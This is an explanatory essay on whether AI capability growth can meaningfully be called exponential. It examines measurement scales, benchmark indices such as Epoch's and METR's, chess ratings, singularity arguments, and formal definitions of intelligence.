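# Can machine intelligence be said to grow exponentially? Measuring growth across different kinds of AI system

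## The claim that machine intelligence grows exponentially, and what it assumes

The claim that machine intelligence grows exponentially means that AI systems improve by a constant factor over equal periods of time. Researchers, journalists and AI companies make this claim, often with a figure such as a doubling every seven months. The figures come from intelligence measures, which are rules that assign numbers to systems and that their users treat as showing how intelligent or generally capable those systems are. Two of the best-known measures produce graphs with very different shapes.

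The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems) into a single score. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the top score on the index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year. The best models without that training gained 6 points a year.

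The other graph comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. The line gets steeper over time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line does. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November 2026 update puts the time horizon of recent models at about one human work week, doubling every 3.6 months.

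Many of the same models appear on both graphs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model scored 5 points higher on the index (154.98, up from 149.97), roughly the gain OpenAI's best model had made between August and December 2025. Its time horizon was 719 minutes, up from 293. The change looks ordinary on the index graph, but on the time-horizon graph the new model looks more than twice as good as its predecessor. The question is whether the shape of either graph reflects AI itself or only the measure on its vertical axis.

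### Exponential growth

Take a quantity that stands at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years. The yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so they keep rising, but each value is exactly twice the one before. Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal span of time. The growth rate is the gain divided by the value at the start of the span, here 100% a year. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double, here one year. Both stay constant for as long as the growth is exponential, and if the doubling time is $T$, the value after a time $t$ is

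$$x(t) = x(0)\cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

A doubling time of seven months therefore multiplies a quantity by about 3.3 in a year, and one of 3.6 months by about 10.

A yearly series of 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 grows super-exponentially, because its growth rate rises from 100% to 400% and it doubles in less and less time. A series of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 adds the same amount each year, so its growth rate falls from 100% to 25%. Someone who says that AI progress is accelerating may mean that the yearly gains are rising, which is true of any exponential growth, or that the growth rate itself is rising, which is a much stronger claim.

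### Inputs and outputs

Some things in AI do grow exponentially. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Computing power is measured in arithmetic operations, money in dollars, and the research workforce in people. All of these measures have a true zero, and twice as many operations means the same thing in 1960 as in 2026, so anyone with the records can check the doubling time.

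These are inputs, whereas the output is what the systems can do, for which nobody has a comparable unit. Exponential growth in inputs need not produce exponential growth in output. A laboratory could double its computing budget every year and get the same modest improvement each time. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration reflects a qualitative change or larger budgets, and doubt that benchmark curves can settle the question.

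### From Good to "three times more capable"

The idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence predates any way of measuring that intelligence. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

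Good gave no unit for intelligence and no growth curve. His argument requires only that some machines are better designers than others, and that better designers make better machines. It does not specify how large each improvement would be. The improvements could halve each time, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, which rises at every step but never reaches 2.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that the rate of growth itself increases over time. The best-known graph in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots the calculations per second that a thousand dollars will buy. In that book, Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity", a rupture in human history brought about by machine intelligence, by 2045. He predicted that the machine intelligence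 created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Calculations per dollar are an input, so using them to predict a billionfold intelligence requires assuming that intelligence rises in step with calculation. The graph provides no evidence for that assumption.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measure inputs and outputs separately. Their inputs are the stock of computing hardware in the United States, in operations per second, and the number of people employed there as computer scientists and systems analysts. Their outputs include the number of AI papers and patents per year, the ratings of chess programs, and results on one test of language modelling and one of image classification. They also built the Aggregate State of the Art in ML (ASOTA) Index from a public database of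 8,858 task-dataset pairs.

The ASOTA Index works somewhat like a stock market index. For each day that someone beats a record, Douglas and Verstyuk compute each improvement as a fraction of the old record. They average these fractions, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries, and scale the average by the ratio of improvements to benchmarks added in the past year. They then multiply the daily results together, and the index is the logarithm of the running product. The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks reach a perfect score because it takes in new benchmarks as researchers introduce them.

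They find roughly exponential growth everywhere, at very different rates. Papers and patents double every ten years. The ASOTA Index and the other performance measures, chess included, double every two and a half to three years. Computing resources double about every two years. To explain the gap between two years and ten, Douglas and Verstyuk use a standard formula from economics,

$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8},$$

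where $Y$ is research output, $K$ is computing power, $L$ is the number of researchers and $A$ is a measure of productivity. The exponents come from American accounts, in which research firms pay about 80% of the value they add to their employees. With the other terms fixed, a doubling of computing power raises output by a factor of only $2^{0.2}$, about 1.15. Five doublings of computing power, or ten years, then yield one doubling of output. For the faster growth of the benchmarks they suggest, among other things, that AI has been taking a rising share of all computing.

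The doubling times for papers and patents are as reliable as any count, but the doubling times for performance depend on choices about how to measure it. Suppose a program's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The formula behind the index gives an improvement of 12.5%. If the benchmark reports errors instead, the same program goes from 20% wrong to 10% wrong, and the formula gives an improvement of 50%. The chess result depends on a similar choice. Douglas and Verstyuk treat a chess rating as already a logarithm, so a program that gains the same number of rating points every year counts as growing exponentially. If the rating itself were taken as the quantity, the same record would be linear.

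More recent writers have mostly dropped the economics and based their claims on task length. O'Neill and colleagues take METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months, and conclude that AI systems are "becoming over three times more capable each year". They extrapolate that systems will be more than 1,000 times as capable as today's within six years, and about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, a 2023 model, by 2030. The arithmetic is right, because six years contain a little over ten doublings. But the doubling is in minutes of human working time, and they offer no argument for treating minutes as a measure of capability. They do add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks, but even if it carried over perfectly, a system that completes tasks three times as long would not have to be three times as capable.

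Press coverage shortens the claim further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) cites METR as saying that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR itself is more guarded, describing the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, taken mainly from software work, and warning that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

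Precise wording matters because at least one company's risk policy depends on how fast AI is progressing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026, the company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. Settling that disagreement requires a scale on which one speed of progress can be twice another. If progress is measured in minutes of task length, its speed doubles every time the task length doubles, even when the doubling time never changes.

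### What a growth claim needs

The claim that "machine intelligence doubles every seven months" can be true only if all the systems in question share a single quantity that ranks them. The differences or ratios between values of that quantity must also be meaningful, and the scale must stay the same as the systems and tests change.

The linguist Emily Bender rejects the idea that machine intelligence is a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The term covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. A growth curve that runs from chess programs to chatbots assumes that both have different amounts of the same thing, and it is not obvious what that would be. Limiting the claim to language models reduces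 this difficulty but does not remove it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update from METR in which some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a job that calls for judgment, its staff found none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

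It is reasonable to assume that models can be ranked over long periods, since those of 2026 are clearly better than those of 2020. The ranking of close rivals, however, can depend on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Which model ranks higher overall therefore depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each subject.

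Whether gaps and ratios mean anything depends on the type of scale. Temperature is the usual example. A person with no thermometer can still rank three days from coldest to hottest. The ranks form an ordinal scale, on which the gap between first and second need not equal the gap between second and third. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but zero is arbitrarily set at the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68, so the same rise is 100% in Celsius and 36% in Fahrenheit. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" has a meaning, because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, the rise is about 3.5%.

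| Type of scale | Example | What one can say about growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Days ranked by warmth | This system is better than that one |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | This year's gain was twice last year's |
| Ratio | Kelvin, metres, dollars | The quantity doubled, or grew by 30% |

A doubling time or a percentage growth rate therefore needs a ratio scale. An interval scale is enough to compare the speed of progress in two periods, as Anthropic's threshold requires, but an ordinal scale is not enough for either growth rates or that comparison.

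Epoch AI presents its index as an interval scale. In theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but a single score means nothing on its own. Epoch set the scale for convenience by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The 5 points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are a rise of about 3%, but would be a rise of 10% if Epoch had set every score 100 points lower. Percentage growth on the index therefore depends on where Epoch put zero. Task length has a true zero, and an hour is twice thirty minutes, so METR can meaningfully report how long task length takes to double. However, equal ratios of task length may not be equal ratios of capability. In its study of whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI first takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns the exponential into roughly a straight line.

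Measuring growth also requires a scale that stays the same. When METR (2026) added and removed tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the growth estimate from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. METR thought the new set better, and accepted what it called a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks were becoming too easy for the models, and the November update added much longer ones. Contributors to the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Epoch's index can change even without a change to an old model's test results, because Epoch estimates all the scores together and results for new models and benchmarks can alter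 the old model's score.

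## Why the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another

METR's time-horizon graph curves upward, and Epoch AI straightens it by taking logarithms. This changes every model's score but keeps the models in the same order. Order-preserving rescalings like this one can turn a rising curve into almost any other rising curve.

Suppose the best model in each of five successive years scores 10, 12, 19, 20 and 40 on some test. If the scores carry only order, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 record the same facts, and progress is linear. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 record them equally well, and progress doubles every year. This works for any series that keeps rising. Replace each level $x$ with the date $g(x)$ on which some system first reached it. If $x(t)$ is the best score at time $t$, then

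$$g(x(t)) = t,$$

which is a straight line. Replacing each level with $2^{g(x)/T}$ gives exponential growth with a doubling time of $T$, and $T$ can be seven months or seven years, as one likes. On an ordinal scale, then, "progress is exponential" means no more than "progress is going up".

### Stevens's rule

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the American psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) worked out which numerical statements each type of scale can support. He was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had failed to agree, after seven years of debate, on whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens proposed that assigning numbers by any consistent rule is measurement, and that the question is what kind of scale the rule produces.

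A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers would leave it as useful as before. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that preserves their order. Those on an interval scale can be changed only by a formula of the form $x' = ax + b$, with $a$ positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Those on a ratio scale can only be multiplied by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. Stevens's rule is that a statistic suits a scale only if it holds under every change the scale permits. Likewise, a statement about growth is meaningful only if every permitted change leaves it true or every permitted change leaves it false.

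An interval scale can compare two gains but cannot show that a score has doubled, because its scores can be rescaled from $x$ to $ax + b$, with $a > 0$. Subtracting one score from another removes $b$, and dividing one gain by another removes $a$, but the ratio of two scores still depends on $b$. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of scores, so it cannot even show whether growth is linear or accelerating.

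Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal, along with scales for the hardness of minerals and the quality of leather. He thought that intelligence tests are meant to approximate interval scales, and that they can be used without defining zero intelligence. He accepted averaging ordinal scores, which is strictly improper but often fruitful, as long as researchers were cautious about their conclusions. But he allowed logarithms only on ratio scales.

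### Chess ratings

Chess programs have played millions of recorded games, so there is far more to go on than a ranking. The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it for human players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

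A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should score 64% of the points in their games. This prediction depends only on the difference between their ratings. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so the scale's zero is arbitrary.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests, makes the same predictions from different numbers. It gives each player a positive strength $s$, and A's expected share of the points is

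$$E_A = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

The odds in A's favour, meaning A's expected points divided by B's, are simply $s_A/s_B$. The two formulas agree if $s = 10^{R/400}$, or equivalently

$$R = 400 \log_{10} s.$$

An Elo rating is thus the logarithm of a strength, apart from the choice of unit and zero.

If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, its odds of beating an opponent that never improves grow by a factor of $10^{50/400}$, or about 1.33, each year. Doubling the odds takes 120 points, so they double about every 2.4 years.

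| Years | Rating lead | Odds in the program's favour | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 12 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score levels off. All three columns describe the same games.

In a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He plotted the Elo ratings of the best programs since the 1980s and found that they had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computer speed and algorithmic efficiency had grown exponentially. Felten suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, with exponential improvement in the designer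 producing only linear improvement in the designs. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then at time $T$ it grows roughly like $T \log T$, which is barely faster than linear.

Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. In his next post, *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten defines an alternative rating, "ExpElo", by exponentiating the Elo rating. He agrees that the two ratings make equivalent predictions and are equally compelling in the abstract, but he prefers Elo because he considers it the natural measure of chess skill. Chess officials adopted Elo long before this debate about AI, and the United States Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

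This shows that Elo is convenient for ranking people, but a class 200 points wide can be described in either system, as one equal step up in rating or as 3.2 times the strength of the class below. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies equations for self-improving AI, takes the opposite view of which number is basic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he calls the Bradley-Terry strength "more fundamental" and Elo just its logarithm. He argues that people who report only linear improvement in chess programs could equally report exponential improvement, but he thinks it is unclear which description is better.

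Strength is easy to interpret because the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other in a single game. But if players instead met in best-of-three matches without draws, the odds of winning a match against a much weaker opponent would grow roughly as the square of the strength ratio, so they would double in half the time. Improvement would still be exponential, but the doubling time would depend on the rules of the competition.

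When a commenter argued that players can only be ranked, so any numerical measure of their skill is arbitrary, Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess". His reply weakens his argument about self-improvement, because $T \log T$ is close to linear only on the scale he started with. Exponentiating that scale, as ExpElo does for chess, turns $T \log T$ into $T^T$, which grows faster than any exponential.

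### Perfect play

Felten also argued that chess ratings would soon stop rising on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. A program that makes one mistake every two games plays perfectly in half its games, and in those it does as well as a perfect opponent. Even if it loses all the others, it scores at least 25%, which puts it no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. Felten put perfect play at around 3600, citing the computer scientist Ken Regan's research on the error rates of chess programs. The leading program, Stockfish, was rated about 3400, and Google DeepMind's new program, AlphaZero, perhaps 3500. Ratings were rising by about 50 points a year, so he expected them to level off within a few years.

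More than eight years later, they are still rising. In May 2026 the blitz (fast chess) list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. That figure alone does not refute Felten, because lists differ in their zero points and playing conditions. For example, Banks (2026) reported in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on one of the group's lists and 3829 on another, each for a variant of chess with altered starting positions.

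Matches between successive versions of the same program are a better test. Stockfish 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that lost a famous match to AlphaZero. Version 16 gained up to 50 points on version 15, versions 17 and 18 gained up to 46 each, and version 19 gained up to 44. These gains total up to 336 points, without counting versions 12 to 15, while Felten's prediction left room for about 200. Version 15 came out in April 2022 and testers had version 19 by September 2026, so the last four releases gained at most about 42 points a year. The developers' figures come from matches against the previous version, and gains against other programs may be smaller. Even so, Stockfish's progress has not flattened as predicted.

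No program can ever rank above perfect play, but whether a graph levels off as programs approach it depends on the scale. If we measured programs by the average number of moves between mistakes, a program that erred on 1% of moves would score 100 and one that erred on 0.1% would score 1,000. Perfect play would score infinity, so if a program halved its error rate every two years, its score would keep growing exponentially. Ord gives a similar example, the average time between failures, which goes to infinity as reliability approaches 100%.

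Felten thought error rates were a clear natural measure for many other AI tasks, such as recognising images. An error rate has a true zero, and "half as many errors" has a definite meaning. But his *Singularity Skepticism 4* shows that the benefit to users follows a different curve. In his model, a right answer is worth more than a wrong one, and people use the AI only once it makes fewer errors than they do. Suppose people get 8% of images wrong, a right answer is worth $10 and a wrong one nothing, and the AI's error rate falls from 32% to 16%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% in successive years. The value of an answer stays at $9.20 for the first three years, then rises to $9.60, $9.80 and $9.90. Meanwhile, the error rate halves every year and the number of images per error doubles. A natural unit makes each of these statements precise, but we would still have to decide which quantity is intelligence.

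### Exponential hardware, linear performance

In the philosophical literature, Thorstad (2024) makes much the same argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which gives several reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will rapidly become far more intelligent than people. One is that intelligence grows more slowly than quantities such as computing power. He writes that, across almost any metric, exponential growth in computing has led "at best to linear growth in performance". Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore need computing to grow faster than exponentially.

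His evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The paper collects records of computing power and performance in five fields and estimates how much performance improves when computing power rises tenfold.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold rise in computing | What the unit means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | A logarithm of the odds, which rise 4.0-fold |
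| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | A logarithm of the odds, which rise 4.1-fold |
| Weather forecasts, 3 days ahead | Average temperature error | −0.33 °F | Degrees, with zero for a perfect forecast |
| Protein folding | Similarity of predicted to actual structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | A score with a fixed maximum |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success rate, with the trend over time removed | +43 percentage points | A share of wells, but adjusted values can exceed 100% |

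Thorstad's premise about hardware is sound. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power grew by 38% a year in chess, 95% in Go and about 50% in weather forecasting. Only their figure for proteins is weak, because it comes from five models, too few to establish a trend.

The premise about performance is much less secure. For chess and Go, growth is linear because it is measured in Elo. If the odds of winning rise about fourfold whenever computing power rises tenfold, then strength, measured by those odds, grows as computing power raised to the power 0.6, and exponential growth in hardware produces exponential growth in strength. At the rate of hardware growth in chess, strength grows by a little over 20% a year. Measured this way, chess and Go follow a power law, the relationship economic theory usually assumes between inputs and outputs, although Thompson and colleagues present their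 finding as a departure from that theory.

They also fit power laws by taking the logarithm of the Elo rating, and find an exponent of only 0.05 for chess. Elo has no true zero, so Stevens's restriction on logarithms rules this out. For programs rated around 2000, adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent to about 0.035 without changing the result of any game.

The protein-structure and oil-well results provide little evidence about the shape of long-run growth. A score capped at 100 cannot grow exponentially for long, so using one will always favour Thorstad's conclusion. The oil result also comes from a single company. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four, but dropped two for lack of data and a third because they distrusted its figures.

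Weather forecasting is his best case, because it has a natural unit and the gains in that unit are slow. The average error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while computing power grew enormously. Another natural unit, the number of days ahead that a forecast stays equally accurate, also shows slow gains. In Thompson and colleagues' estimates, each extra day ahead adds about 0.45 °F of error, so ten times the computing power extends a forecast by roughly three-quarters of a day at the same accuracy. Even this record does not establish a linear trend, because a power law fits almost as well. A straight line explains 94% of the variation in three-day errors, while a power law in which each tenfold rise in computing power cuts the error by about 8% explains 92%. A straight line also cannot continue forever, because it would eventually predict errors below zero.

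Scaling laws are another exception to "at best linear". They relate the resources used to train a model to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new data, and a footnote in Thorstad's article notes that they are power laws. If the loss falls as a power of computing, exponential growth in computing cuts the loss by the same percentage every year, which is an exponential decline, though possibly a slow one.

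The last step in the argument goes from performance to intelligence. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. He asks anyone who thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent to explain what they mean by intelligence. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that intelligence grew linearly, which also needs a scale on which equal intervals represent equal differences in intelligence. His argument therefore works well against people such as Kurzweil, who infer explosive growth in intelligence from explosive growth in hardware, but it does not show that intelligence has grown slowly.

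Thorstad invites his opponents to supply plausible metrics that consistently grow exponentially. Metrics that grow this way are easy to find, such as the odds of winning at chess and the time horizon METR introduced after his article appeared. The disagreement is over whether such metrics are plausible, which their growth curves can't settle.

### Order, dates and lags

Some facts about progress stay the same under every order-preserving rescaling. The ranking of systems is unchanged by definition. The date on which a system first reached a given level is also unchanged, because rescaling changes only the number assigned to that level. We can therefore also compare how long two developers took to get from one level to another, and how many months one is behind the other.

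*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses such a lag to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Raschka takes the scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

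The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so Kimi's score was 8% lower. If Artificial Analysis squared all its scores, Kimi's would be 16% lower, but the lag would still be 93 days. Lags also have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that Ergo was nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Stevens noted that periods of time form a ratio scale, whereas calendar dates form an interval scale.

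Lags can also be compared across measures that share no unit. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index since January 2026, which Epoch AI translates into four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's task lengths to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months, during which task length grows by a factor of 1.74. We can't tell whether 8 points is a bigger gap than a factor of 1.74, but the lags of four and 4.4 months are similar.

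The lag between two developers doesn't show how fast either is improving. Open-weight models could always trail by three months whether progress was linear, exponential or close to a standstill. The lag also grows between the follower's releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

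The choice of tests matters more, because the ranking depends on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Two indices from the same company can also disagree. The Progress Index places Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on the company's Intelligence Index and Fable 5.1 scored 53, with only Claude Opus 5.5 ahead, at 58. Because Fable 5.1 scored below Kimi on that index, the lag would be measured from the release of a different model.

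## Whether systems that differ in kind share one quantity called intelligence

The language models that Raschka compares can take the same tests, but many systems that people call intelligent cannot. Stockfish plays chess better than any person and does nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A language model answers questions and writes software, and a person does a little of all this and much more. Before anyone can draw a growth curve through such systems, it must at least be possible to rank them.

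The safest rule is to rank one system above another only if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs may have no ranking. Stockfish 19 ranks above Stockfish 11 because both only play chess and the newer version plays it better. Stockfish and AlphaFold have no ranking because each can do something the other can't. A person loses every game to Stockfish but can read a newspaper. Language models know more languages than any person, but none that Hong tried met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The rule ranks none of the six possible pairs among Stockfish, AlphaFold, a language model and a person.

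Longer lists of tasks make matters worse. Suppose two systems have unrelated strengths, so that each is equally likely to be the better one at any given task. The chance that one of them is better at all $n$ tasks is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which is 1 in 2 for two tasks and 1 in 512 for ten. Adding a task can undo a ranking but can never reverse it.

When systems are compared on every task that a computer could set, none ranks above any other. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any two systems that sometimes act differently, one possible task leads both to the first point where their actions differ, then rewards the first system forever for its action there and never rewards the second. Another task does the opposite, so neither system is at least as good as the other at every task. The proof works even if one system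 is a program that does nothing. To rank unlike systems, someone therefore has to choose which tasks count and how much.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to make that choice on principle is Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives a system's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a maze. The universal intelligence of a system $\pi$ is

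$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the system's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

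The formula can rank systems of different kinds. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment. It ranks below a crude learning program that records which action has brought the highest reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter do not know how a person would rank. They suggest that people might not score far above some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

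Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. More seriously, a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the formal theory, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A earns 0.9 in environment X and 0.1 in environment Y, while system B earns 0.2 in X and 0.8 in Y. On one machine, X takes 10 bits to describe and Y takes 12, so X has four times the weight and A beats B by 3.7 to 1.6 (in units of the smaller weight). On another machine, X takes 12 bits and Y takes 10, so B beats A by 3.4 to 1.3.

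Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem but expect it to be minor for highly intelligent systems, provided the reference machine is simple. Leike and Hutter show that without this condition, any program, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes on a suitably chosen reference machine. On another, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of a perfectly intelligent system, scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify the natural ones.

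Other critics object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that take fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Equal weights would not solve the problem, because they would make everything equally intelligent. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over every possible problem.

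Even with an agreed reference machine, universal intelligence could not grow exponentially for long, because every score lies between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter mention a version in which a system that acts at random scores ½. No system can reach 1, so in that version no system could be twice as intelligent as one that acts at random.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to a chosen range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

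$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in the chosen range. For each task:

- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it.
- $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course.
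- $G_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is high if the behaviour that works in the test differs greatly from what the system started with and what worked in training.
- $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge that the system had before training, and $E_{T,C}$ is the relevant new information it received during training.

The last three quantities come from the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute this score exactly either.

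Dividing by knowledge and experience can reverse a ranking based on performance. Suppose a task counts as solved at 75% accuracy. System A reaches 80% after a handful of examples. System B starts with a library of worked solutions, trains on millions more and reaches 95%. B scores higher on a benchmark, but both have solved the task, and accuracy above the threshold doesn't count in the formula. If knowledge and experience add up to 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, and the other terms are equal, the formula makes A twice as intelligent as B.

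Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could only play a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet argues that with enough training data, even a table that looks up the most similar past situation could master any video game. So a laboratory could improve a system's performance every year by adding data, without increasing its intelligence in Chollet's sense.

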